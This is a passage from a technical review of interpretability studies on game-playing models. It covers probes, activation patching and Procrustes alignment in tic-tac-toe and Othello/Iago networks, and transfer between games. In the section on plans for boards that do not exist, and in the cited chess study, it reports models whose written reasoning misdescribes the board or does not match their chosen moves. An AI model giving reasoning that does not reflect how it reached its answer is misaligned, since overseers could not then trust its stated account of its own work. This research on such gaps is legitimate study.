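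Nagar and Tan trained the autoencoders on general text so that they would find concepts the models already used, rather than ones that merely reflected the tic-tac-toe data. They then reconstructed the activations for every position from selected features and used t-SNE, a method that draws a map with similar items close together. For each property, they calculated F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. A large F means that the map's main axis separates the groups well. These are the values at layer 12 of 28:

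| Property | F before training | F after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 |

The stage of the game replaced whose turn it was as the most prominent property. The turn became prominent again in later layers, with an F value of 5,484 at layer 24, probably because the choice between the numbers for X and those for O depends on it there. The F value for the strategic situation more than doubled but remained low, and the probes showed no corresponding improvement.

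This map only weakly supports the claim that training made the stage of the game more important. t-SNE mainly keeps neighbouring points together, and its axes need not match any direction in the original activations. The researchers therefore ran a second check on the raw activations, without t-SNE or an autoencoder. Along the axis with the most variation, the share explained by the turn fell from 15% to 6%, while the share explained by the stage stayed near 20%. This confirms that the turn became less prominent in the middle of the network, but not that the stage became more prominent.

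Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing features when there is little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to networks with random weights and often got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. The probe results are more reliable here because they do not depend on the autoencoders.

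### Swapping activations between boards

Activation patching tests whether information affects the model's choice. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in where one of the opponent's marks stood. The same player was to move on both boards, and each board had a single best move that differed from the other board's. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board.

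Without patching, the model chose the first board's best move in 72 pairs and the second board's in 10. After a patch at layer 25, it chose the second board's best move in 66. The same patch at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change its behaviour. The information that determines the move therefore seems to reach the answer position after layer 21. If the patch is applied earlier, later layers can still retrieve the original board from elsewhere in the text and undo its effect.

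Layer 25 is close to the output, so the patch might have copied a finished answer. But when the researchers patched in activations from an unrelated board, that board's move carried over in only 12 of 100 cases. A finished answer should usually have carried over if the move was also legal on the receiving board, so this control counts against that explanation. The last layers may combine the patched activations with remaining information about the original position.

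Neither possibility explains how the model computed the move. Moving an opponent's mark can change the best move by creating an immediate threat, which a simple blocking rule would detect, or by changing the result of a longer sequence of moves. The researchers could sort the pairs by how many moves ahead a player must look to see the difference. If patching worked only for immediate threats, the model would probably be using short tactical rules.

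In another experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for boards with X to move and those with O to move, then added multiples of it at each of six layers. The model never switched from X's numbers to O's or back. This is a problem for their conclusion that the model improved by relying more on prompt information such as the turn. The model surely uses the turn somewhere, since it gives valid answers, and they had shown that training changed how prominent the turn was in the middle layers. But the experiments do not connect that change to the model's better play.

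### Plans for boards that do not exist

The traces sometimes contain plans that look like search. In one published example, the model plays O in this position:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | X |
| X | X | |
| | O | X |

The move proposed in the trace is the right-hand square of the middle row. According to the trace, X will then have to take the centre to block, and O can force a win. But X already holds the centre, and O is losing. Nagar and Tan note that the number of marks given in the trace is also wrong, yet the model chooses an optimal move.

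Any legal move would have been optimal here, because only two squares are empty and whichever one O takes, X wins immediately on the other. The example shows that the model can write a plan for a board that doesn't exist, but not that it can still find a good move when it does.

In another example, X holds the top-middle square and the centre, O holds the bottom-middle square, and O is to move. The model wrongly states in its trace that O has two marks and that only one square is empty, but it again chooses an optimal move. This is slightly better evidence, but four of the six legal moves are optimal, since any corner draws and only the two remaining side squares lose to a fork.

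In a third trace, the model, playing X, identifies the centre as the winning square, but for the wrong reason. The trace describes the centre as completing a diagonal, but O holds one end of that diagonal, and the win comes from the middle row. In a fourth trace, O needs to block the middle column at once. The trace describes the board as full, although four squares are empty, and the model takes a corner instead of blocking.

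These examples show that the model sometimes describes the board incorrectly when planning. They do not show how often this happens or whether the errors affect its moves. Researchers could compare the model's accuracy after correct and incorrect descriptions, using only positions with a single best move. If accuracy were the same, the model would probably be choosing moves without relying on the description.

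Larger models can also learn to play well while their reasoning stops matching their moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chess. When they first taught it to name the best move directly, reinforcement learning improved its play, but its answers often did not follow from its reasoning. When they first taught it sequences of several good moves, its reasoning mostly still matched its answers, and it played about equally well. Another language model judged whether the reasoning and answers matched, so the measurement is imperfect. Still, the result suggests that this mismatch may depend on what a model learns before reinforcement learning, and not only on its size.

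### Where search could still occur

The probes could have missed search because Nagar and Tan read activations from 11 of the largest model's 28 layers and tested only seven types of property, none of which was a future move. A model could represent the opponent's next reply without any of the probes detecting it. Probing for future moves would be a more direct test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a probe that read the best move two turns ahead from Leela's network with 92% accuracy on a set of chess puzzles.

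The researchers took their readings before the trace began, so they would have missed any search written in it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports readings from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both before and after it reasoned about a route to a goal. After reasoning, the next action was easier to read, but sequences of five or more actions were harder to read. Similar readings in tic-tac-toe could show whether a trace changes what the model represents about the moves to come.

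The models' final answers, however, already include any benefit from a written search, so they are the best evidence that the largest model did not search reliably. A player who searched should do best near the end of the game, where there is least to search. With at most two squares empty, a player has no more than two lines to examine, each at most two moves long. In these positions the largest model chose a best move 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for random legal play. This gain was only 30% of the possible improvement over chance, compared with 40% in positions with five or more legal moves.

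This result could still reflect either poor search or poor reading of the board. A model that misreads the board as full cannot search it properly, however few squares remain. Asking the model about the board before it moves would help distinguish the two.

Nagar and Tan suggest that their reward did little to encourage the models to learn search, because it depended on the move and not on how the model found it. They also point to the fixed amount of computation for each token, although this limit matters less when the model writes out its search in a trace.

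A small model can learn to write out a search. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they taught the models to write out several possible continuations as a tree. Reinforcement learning then made the models better at proposing good moves and at choosing the best one they had considered. On hard puzzles, the models sometimes started choosing correct moves that they had almost never chosen before.

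The search trees became wider but hardly any deeper, and the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. Even with a format designed for search, training improved the models' choice of candidate moves more than their ability to follow the consequences. The tic-tac-toe models had no such training, so their failure to search reliably may be due as much to how they were trained as to the limits of what models of this size can learn.

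## Inside a network trained on Othello and a relabelled copy of it

The small tic-tac-toe models learned only one game, so they cannot show whether a network handles two isomorphic games in the same way internally. In *MetaOthello*, Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato trained a network on both ordinary Othello and Iago, its relabelled copy. They found that the network represents the two boards in different directions but with almost exactly the same geometry.

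### Othello-GPT and its hidden board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

The method comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It received each game as a list of squares, one token per move, and each of its eight layers passed on 512 numbers per token. It learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or shown a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with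 93% before training.

Memorising games can't explain why the network so rarely predicts illegal moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another version of the network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the activations. A two-layer probe misread 1.7% of squares in the trained network, compared with about 26% in an untrained one. Simpler, linear probes, which only measure how far the activations point in certain directions, did badly at labelling squares black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move. A linear probe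 then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a stricter standard than probe accuracy, under which a feature represents something only if it also plays a causal role in the network's behaviour. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets this standard. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one square in that representation by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it.

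### Iago, or Othello in code

Iago is Othello with its tokens permuted, so the token for c4 in Othello might stand for g7 in Iago. Every Iago game is therefore an Othello game written in a fixed code, which makes the two games isomorphic.

The main text of *MetaOthello* describes the two vocabularies as disjoint, but its appendix lists only 66 tokens: 64 for the squares, one for passing and one for padding. Both games therefore use the same tokens with different meanings, and the network has to infer from the moves which game it is in. This is probably easy. If the permutation is random, there is about a 77% chance that the two games share no opening token, in which case the first token reveals the game.

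The network had the same size as Othello-GPT and trained on 20 million random games of each kind. Chawla and colleagues scored its predictions with

α = 1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U)

where P is the true probability of each next move, Q is the network's prediction and U gives every move on the board the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A perfect prediction scores 1, a blind guess scores 0, and a confidently wrong prediction scores below 0. Suppose there are eight legal moves and the network spreads 99% of its probability evenly over them. Its score is then about 0.995.

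The mixed network scored 0.992 on Othello and 0.991 on Iago. Networks trained on only one of the games scored 0.995 and 0.994, so learning both lowered the scores only slightly. This would happen whether the network reused the same parts for both games or had room for two separate sets.

### Comparing directions with Procrustes alignment

Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes on the mixed network for each game. With 64 squares and three possible contents per square, this gave 192 directions per layer for each game, such as "c3 is mine". They compared each Othello direction with the matching Iago direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles.

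The average similarity was about 0.03, no higher than for random directions. So the direction that represents "c3 is mine" in Othello is unrelated to the one that represents it in Iago.

Two sets of directions can differ in this way and still have the same geometry. Suppose three directions for Othello point at 0°, 50° and 120° on a sheet of paper, and their partners for Iago point at 90°, 140° and 210°. Each direction is at a right angle to its partner, so the average similarity is 0, but rotating the Othello set by 90° makes all three pairs match exactly. If the second Iago direction pointed at 200° instead, no rotation could match all three.

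Given matrices A and B whose rows are the two sets of directions, Procrustes alignment finds the matrix R that makes AR as close as possible to B while preserving all lengths and angles. R is therefore a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The exact solution comes from singular value decomposition, which factors AᵀB as UΣVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and angles and Σ only stretches. The best R is UVᵀ.

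This alignment raised the similarity between the Othello and Iago directions from 0.03 to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can make even unrelated directions more similar, because it has 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 in one set of probe directions. Aligning shuffled, random directions raised their similarity to 0.68. The real directions scored far higher, so the two sets have nearly the same pattern of angles.

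Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once. The error bars on these similarities show variation among the 192 directions, not among training runs, so another run could produce a different arrangement.

### Turning a game of Othello into Iago

Comparing probes tests only how the network represents the board, but its activations contain much else. For a broader test, the researchers ran the same games through the network in both notations and collected the paired activations. They then fitted a single rotation, across all layers and all points in the game, to bring the Othello activations as close as possible to the Iago ones.

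Next, the researchers gave the network new Othello games, applied the rotation at one layer and let the remaining layers run unchanged. They scored the output as if the game had been Iago. Without the rotation, the score was about −2.9 because the network confidently predicted Othello tokens. With the rotation at any of layers 1 to 7, the network predicted Iago moves almost as well as in a real Iago game.

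The exception was layer 8. Rotating the activations there worked well for the first prediction but less well as the game went on. Layer 8 is the last layer, so the rotation can only translate the finished output. Chawla and colleagues argue that this is enough early on, when predicting a move is close to swapping one token for another. Later in the game, the activations contain more of what earlier layers computed in the Othello form, and a rotation at the end can't correct all of it.

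The later layers used the rotated activations to produce legal moves, which is stronger evidence than the match between probes. It's less surprising that one rotation worked at so many layers, because each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total. Much of what an early layer adds is still there several layers later, so a rotation that fits one layer is likely to fit the next.

### One mechanism or two copies

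The network could use a single mechanism to work out which discs change colour in both games, or a separate mechanism for each notation. Either could produce a match after rotation, because any representation of the board has to satisfy the same constraints in both games. For example, a square can't be both "mine" and "empty", and a captured line of discs changes owner together. Two representations learned separately might well arrange their directions at similar angles.

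Continuing a game after rotation also doesn't show whether the network has one shared model of the game or two copies. If there are two copies, the rotation puts the position into the form that the Iago copy uses, and that copy can continue the game. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with one shared model or with several that have a similar structure.

The similarity of 0.03 before rotation does count against the simplest kind of sharing, in which the network translates each Iago token into its square and keeps one board for both games, much as a person might play Number Scrabble by drawing a grid. "c3 is mine" would then have the same direction in either notation, and the probes would match without rotation.

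The network might instead use the same directions for different squares. Nanda and colleagues found that in Othello-GPT, the direction for "this square is empty" is nearly opposite to the first layer's output when that square's token appears, with an average similarity of −0.86. In the mixed network, one token can mean c4 in Othello and g7 in Iago. If the first layer's output for that token is similar in both games, the direction for "c4 is empty" in Othello would match the one for "g7 is empty" in Iago. Pairing the probes by token instead of by square would test this. The network would still have to treat the two games differently, because tokens for squares that form a line in one game stand for squares scattered across the board in the other.

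Two further controls would help distinguish a shared mechanism from copies. The first is to align the probes from a network trained only on Othello with those from a network trained only on Iago. These networks have no parts in common, so if their directions also reach a similarity of 0.98, the match inside the mixed network is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Chawla and colleagues have already trained both networks.

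The other control is to disable parts of the mixed network one at a time and measure how much performance drops on each game. If one mechanism handles both games, disabling part of it should hurt performance on Othello and Iago about equally. If the network has two copies of the mechanism, one for each game, disabling some parts should severely hurt performance on one game and leave the other unaffected.

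### Games with the same notation and different rules

Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on Othello together with games with different rules. These games aren't isomorphic to Othello, but each token stands for the same square as it does in Othello.

In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. If Black traps three white discs, Othello turns all three black, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle one white. The result is the same in both games when a move traps only one or two discs in a line, which is why many sequences of moves stay legal in both for a long time. DelFlank differs much more from Othello, since it starts from another position, allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board.

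| Games in the network | What differs | Similarity as they stand | Similarity after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello and NoMidFlip | which trapped discs change colour | about 0.95 in early and late layers | up to about 0.05 higher |
| Othello and DelFlank | starting position, legal moves and captures | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Othello and Iago | which token stands for which square | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

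Before rotation, the relabelled copy of Othello has the representation least similar to Othello's, even though the two games are the same. The two games with different rules have much more similar representations. The notation therefore seems to affect where the network stores a board more than the rules do.

The researchers confirmed that the network uses the shared directions in the games with different rules. When they edited the board in one game with the probe from the other, the predicted moves changed nearly as reliably as they did with that game's own probe.

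A network that represents the board in nearly the same way for Othello and NoMidFlip must still represent where the two games differ. Its directions for a square differed more between the games when the state of that square differed more often. In the last layer, the chance that a square's state differed accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for the parts that decide which rules to apply. They zeroed the output of one part at a time and measured how much less clearly the network identified the game. They found a short path through three parts: a block of neurons in layer 4, one attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) in layer 5, and a block of neurons in layer 5. The block in layer 4 was active mainly for squares on which the games differed.

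They tested this path on sequences legal in both games, measuring how the network split its probability between next moves legal only in Othello and those legal only in NoMidFlip. Without intervention, 48% of this probability went to the Othello moves. Pushing the path's activations towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Disabling the path only slightly reduced the total probability on legal moves, from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%.

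There is good evidence that the network uses a shared representation of the board for Othello and NoMidFlip, with a small, separate mechanism for the difference in rules. The evidence for Iago is more limited, although the same method of disabling parts of the network would work there too.

The network handled DelFlank differently. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in Othello beyond about 12 moves, so longer sequences that fitted both games were rare in its training. When the researchers gave it such sequences, it processed them as Othello. In layer 5, the Othello probes classified about 99% of squares correctly, compared with about 67% for the DelFlank probes. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the DelFlank figure to 77%, which suggests that the early layers had selected Othello and that the representation of the DelFlank board had degraded as a result.

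### Separate vocabularies and anchor tokens

An earlier study seems to contradict the result for Iago. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained networks of the same design on Othello games written in several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares. They wanted to know when a network that learns several languages represents the same content the same way in each.

The researchers trained a probe to read the board from games in one language, then used it unchanged on games in another. When the two languages had no tokens in common, the probe read 53% of squares correctly, the same as if it had labelled every square empty. It read over 96% correctly in the language it was trained on. The researchers then added anchor tokens, which stand for the same square in both languages. One anchor raised accuracy on the other language to 82%, and two raised it to 97%.

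Hua and colleagues concluded that networks don't form a common representation across all languages without help, while Chawla and colleagues concluded that the representation is largely independent of notation. Most of this disagreement comes from how they compared the two boards. Hua and colleagues applied their probes without trying a rotation, and before rotation the Othello and Iago probes were also no more alike than chance. The languages without anchors might have had the same geometry too, and aligning their activations would show whether they did.

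The set-ups also differ in other ways:

| | mOthello | MetaOthello, Othello and Iago |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | a separate set for each language | the same 64 for both games, with different meanings |
| Tokens with the same meaning in both | none, unless the researchers add anchors | the pass token, and any square that keeps its token |
| Probes | two layers, used without rotation | linear, compared before and after rotation |
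| Training | 20 million games in total, 9 passes through the data | 20 million games of each kind, 250 passes |

Iago may have had anchors by accident, because the permutation applies only to squares, so the pass token means the same in both games, and a random permutation of 64 squares leaves one in place on average. Given how much a single anchor helped in mOthello, it's puzzling that the Othello and Iago directions stayed unrelated. The reason may be that nearly every token in Iago has a different meaning in Othello, whereas no token in mOthello means different things in different languages.

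The results with anchors are also better evidence of sharing than a match after rotation, because Hua and colleagues tested whether the network used the common board. In a network with aligned languages, they edited the board with a probe trained on the other language. The predictions then had 0.20 errors on average, compared with 0.19 when they used the language's own probe. Without alignment, the other language's probe gave 2.75 errors, about as many as with no edit.

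In a network trained on 20 languages without anchors, some groups of languages shared a representation and others did not. The groups also depended on the random seed, which is a reason to do more than one training run for Iago.

### A common board without common learning

If a network uses one mechanism for two notations, improving it in one should improve it in the other. Hua and colleagues tested this by training networks only on games that began with the same three moves, which left them room to improve. They then trained the networks further on games with any opening, but in only one notation.

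The networks improved in that language but not in the other. This was expected when the two languages had unrelated representations, but it also happened with eight anchor tokens, when the representations matched closely. Performance in the other language declined. People who practised one disguised version of tic-tac-toe also transferred little of what they learned to the next, although networks and people may fail for very different reasons.

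The researchers did get learning to carry over between two languages by having the network read games in either one but always predict the next move in a third set of tokens. Further training in one language then helped the other as well, and for the simplest pair of languages, both improved by about the same amount. This suggests that the earlier networks represented the board the same way for both languages but learned separately how to turn it into moves in each.

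Repeating this test on the network trained on Othello and Iago would be useful. A negative result would not prove that the network has two copies, because its separate outputs might block transfer, as they seem to have done in mOthello. But if practice at Othello improved its play at Iago, two independent copies would not explain the improvement well.

### Legal moves and good moves

None of these experiments can show a shared search procedure, because the main networks were trained on random games and never learned to choose good moves. Li and colleagues state that they did not train Othello-GPT to play well or to win, and Nanda and colleagues contrast it with AlphaZero, a program that learned to win games.

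The scoring also penalises a preference for good moves. In a random game, every legal move is equally likely, so a perfect prediction gives the best and worst moves the same probability. In the earlier position with eight legal moves, a network that put half its probability on the best move and spread the rest evenly over the other seven would score about 0.85, well below a network that gives all eight equal probability.

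Finding legal moves also requires no look-ahead, because a player only has to check whether a disc on an empty square would trap anything on the present board. The network may not always need to work out the whole board first. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often computed all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts, since a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions, so it used the board too.

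Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 110,000 championship games, in which players were trying to win. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, but its training favoured good moves over bad ones. Researchers could relabel those games as Iago, train one network on both sets, and test whether a preference for good moves, as well as the board, carries over when they rotate the activations. Since a network can imitate strong players without searching, evidence of search would still have to come from its representations of future moves.

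## Whether one procedure can serve several games in the same model

The network in *MetaOthello* learned two isomorphic games, but it learned nothing else and did not play to win. A general-purpose language model that plays both tic-tac-toe and Number Scrabble well might use one procedure for both or a separate one for each. None of the studies described so far compared such a model's activations on two isomorphic games, and no other study seems to have done so. The nearest evidence comes from models that researchers trained to search, and from experiments on whether skills and internal components carry over between tasks.

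### Training a model to write out a search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of four games: chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex (in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board). Each training example starts with commands that name the game and the outputs the model should give. The model learned to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, estimate each one's chance of winning and name the best. Game-playing programs supplied the chances of winning used in training.

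The researchers added search in two ways. In the first, an ordinary program ran MCTS and asked the model for the positions and values it needed. The table shows ratings on a separate scale for each game, so only comparisons along a row mean anything:

| Game | No search | 100 simulations | Most simulations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1317 | 1435 | 1707 (2,000) |
| Chess960 | 1213 | 1377 | 1602 (2,000) |
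| Connect Four | 98 | 342 | 499 (1,000) |
| Hex | 713 | 884 | 1048 (500) |

Search clearly helped in all four games, though a small part of each gain may come from a change in how the researchers turned the model's estimates into scores, which by itself added 50 points in chess. The same search program worked for all four games, but it ran outside the network. The model supplied knowledge of each game, though not the rules of Hex, because it had not learned to track Hex positions well enough.

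In the second method, the model writes out the search itself. Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on a mixture in which 40% of the examples were search trees written as text. The prompt sets the tree's depth and width. The model first estimates the value of every move, then writes out the position after each of the best few, estimates the value of the replies, and carries the results back to the first move.

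Suppose the model first estimates a 60% chance of winning with move P and 55% with move Q. It then writes out the position after P and finds a reply that gives the opponent a 70% chance of winning, so its estimate for P falls to 30%. The best reply to Q gives the opponent 48%, so the estimate for Q becomes 52% and the model chooses Q. In one published chess example, the model's first estimates favoured the wrong move, and looking one step further led it to the only winning move.

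The written trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and the model played better chess when it wrote larger ones. This suggests that the trees affected its choices, unlike the deep lines in four-in-a-row traces, which models mostly seemed to ignore. However, Schultz and colleagues report the playing strength of the version that writes trees only for chess, so although one model played four games, the published results do not show a model searching in writing across several games.

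The experiment shows that a transformer can carry out minimax in its own text if its training includes enough examples, but not that ordinary language models learn to do so. This model was trained on billions of positions and on trees built with the help of a chess engine, and it can't hold a conversation. One could test whether the procedure is general by training the model on the rules and position values of both chess and Connect Four, but on search trees only for chess, and then prompting it for Connect Four trees. If those trees were correct, the model would have learned something about searching that doesn't depend on chess.

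### Training on one game and testing on another

If a model uses one search procedure for many games, practising one game should help it play others. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play themselves at tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. In Kuhn poker, each player holds one card from a three-card deck and bets without seeing the other's card. They then tested the models on games not used in training, including Snake, in which players steer snakes around a grid, and Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling a die.

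These are win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Snake | Pig Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 24.5% | 31.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Base model, before self-play | 17.5% | 21.5% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 56.6% | 24.4% | 28.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 31.0% | 48.5% | 27.7% | 98.8% |
| Trained on negotiation | 27.7% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 98.6% |
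| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 52.7% | 48.5% | 25.2% | 97.6% |

The jump in Pig Dice probably comes from giving usable answers or understanding the rules, rather than from a transfer of planning skill. Luck matters so much in that game that even a poor planner would probably win more than the model's initial 0.2% of games. Training on any of the three games fixed the problem, and so did ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow directions and has nothing to do with Pig Dice. Before self-play, the base model also did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe, which again suggests trouble with the rules or the answer format.

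Transfer between the training games was much weaker. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the win rate at Kuhn poker by only three percentage points and left it below random play. Training on Kuhn poker brought tic-tac-toe to slightly above random play. These results are evidence against a broad improvement in strategy, but not very strong evidence against shared search, because searching a game with hidden cards has to work differently from minimax on a board both players can see.

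Liu and colleagues argue that each game teaches a distinct skill. When the three specialists played one another, the tic-tac-toe specialist won 56.0% of its games of Snake, and the poker specialist won 91.7% at Pig Dice. But against Gemini, the specialists were almost equal at both games. At Pig Dice, the negotiation specialist beat Gemini nearly every time but won 1.1% of its games against the other two specialists. Such a lopsided result in a dice game looks more like the effect of a fixed bad habit than of slightly poorer judgement about probabilities.

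Self-play also improved results outside games. The 4-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.0% on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, before self-play and 44.5% after training on three games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so the other two games added little. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned to reason through problems, improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. If self-play had taught a new way to search, one might expect that model to gain more. The results fit better with self-play teaching base models to set out their reasoning in an orderly way, which the DeepSeek model could already do.

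The traces contain one hint of something closer to search. GPT-4.1 identified case-by-case analysis in 72% of game traces and 71% of mathematics solutions from late in training. In a published poker example, the model works out how many chips it would have after folding and after calling, then compares them, which is a search one step deep. A habit of listing cases could help with many tasks, but it doesn't show that the model can carry values back through several moves.

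Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues tested transfer more systematically in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026). They divided nine games, including Taboo and Wordle, into 15 player roles and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on records of each role. They tested every copy on every role, using a score meant to separate how well a model plays from how well it follows the rules.

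In experiments by Momentè and colleagues, transfer between games often went in only one direction. In one game, a player describes a grid of characters for a partner to redraw. In another, the partner uses the description to pick the grid out from three. Training on the first game raised the score on the second by 20 points, but training on the second lowered the score on the first by about 13. A single general skill would be more likely to help in both directions. However, the experiments held out only about 20 test games per role, so a few of them could account for many of the differences. Most of the games also reward cooperation rather than looking ahead against an opponent.

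Their results also contain a jump like the one in Pig Dice. All 15 trained copies scored 77 to 90 points higher than the original model at answering another player's yes-or-no questions. Skills from 15 such different roles are unlikely to have produced so uniform a gain. The original model probably had some simple difficulty with the task, such as the form of the answer, which any of the training removed. Momentè and colleagues avoided this problem when they examined particular pairs of roles by keeping only those in which the share of completed games hadn't changed.

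A researcher could train a model on tic-tac-toe and then test it on a different game to see whether training had improved its search or its reading of the rules. The test positions would be sorted by how many moves ahead the model must look. The researcher would give the model a list of legal moves and check that it could identify a completed win. Better search should help mainly with forks and longer sequences, while better reading should help about as much with immediate wins as with forks.

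### The same parts in different tasks

Researchers have compared a language model's internals on two forms of the same task, but not on two forms of the same game. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums such as 44 + 22, written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words. Changing digits into words relabels the problem without changing the arithmetic, much as disguising a game relabels it without changing its structure.

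The typical model solved 87% of the sums in digits but only 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each format, the researchers estimated which of the network's units most influenced the answer and called the top 1% the circuit. On average, about a quarter of the units in the English circuit were also in the circuit for digits, compared with about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. Two random selections of that size would share about 1% of their units.

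Models whose circuit for sums written in English overlapped more with their circuit for sums in digits also solved more of the English sums. Within a model, the digit circuit tended to be more active on English sums the model solved than on those it failed. When the digit circuit was barely active, the model almost never got the answer right, but high activity did not guarantee a correct answer. This is good evidence that models reuse part of the same circuit when they solve a problem in an unfamiliar form.

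This overlap does not establish that the model uses the same procedure for both formats. De Varda and colleagues point out that they can measure which units the two formats engage but not what those units compute. A model might also convert the words into digits before adding, which would produce the same overlap.

A model can use the same component in two games without using the same procedure to play them. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies a small circuit that tracks how much room is left before a target length. A model uses it in tasks as different as predicting where a tweet ends and laying out a plain-text table. If a model used such a counter in two games, perhaps to track how many moves remained, its activations in those games would overlap even if it chose its moves in entirely different ways.

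A model can also use different mechanisms for variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 136 pairs of variants, drawn from four tasks and three models. Some variants changed only the grammar of a sentence or the number of people in it. The circuit for one variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs, and in some pairs neither circuit worked for the other variant. No arithmetic pairs failed in both directions, so a change of wording doesn't always bring in a new mechanism.

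A general-purpose model could play tic-tac-toe and Number Scrabble equally well using a separate method for each. Finding that both games use a few of the same parts of the model would not rule this out.

### Look-ahead that the final layers override

A model might also look ahead in both games but use the result to choose its move in only one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found something like this in Leela Chess Zero, the chess program whose network represents future moves. They ran the network without its usual tree search and fed each layer's activations to the part that picks a move, to see which move the network would have played had it stopped at that layer.

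In 8,648 chess puzzles, the network preferred the correct move in a middle layer but a different one at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and they also collected 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice and nearly half ended in checkmate. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68% of them.

The look-ahead still worked. Probes could still read future moves of the correct line from the activations, and disturbing those moves' squares still affected the probability the network gave the solution. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last block of neurons, which means that much of the change happened at the very end of the network.

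The researchers suspected that the network had learned to favour safe moves, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they shifted its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This change would favour many sacrifices whether or not the network had looked ahead, so the result is persuasive mainly because the other tests had already found the correct line inside the network.

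Leela plays only chess and isn't a language model, so the finding may not carry over. But it shows that a network's look-ahead can work even when it plays the wrong move. If a model played worse when a game was disguised, the disguise might have blocked its search, or it might have triggered a habit that overrode the search's result. Researchers could not distinguish these explanations by recording only the moves played.

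### A proposal: patching between tic-tac-toe and Number Scrabble

The missing experiment would copy activations between matched positions of the two games in one general-purpose model. What follows is a proposal, and nobody appears to have carried it out. It needs pairs of positions that differ slightly but have different best moves. Here is one such pair, using the same magic square as before:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
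|---|---|---|
| Player to move holds | 2 and 3 (top-left, bottom-middle) | 2 and 3 (top-left, bottom-middle) |
| Opponent holds | 7 and 5 (top-middle, centre) | 7 and 9 (top-middle, left edge) |
| Only winning move | 4 (bottom-left), threatening 8 and 9 | 8 (bottom-right), threatening 4 and 5 |

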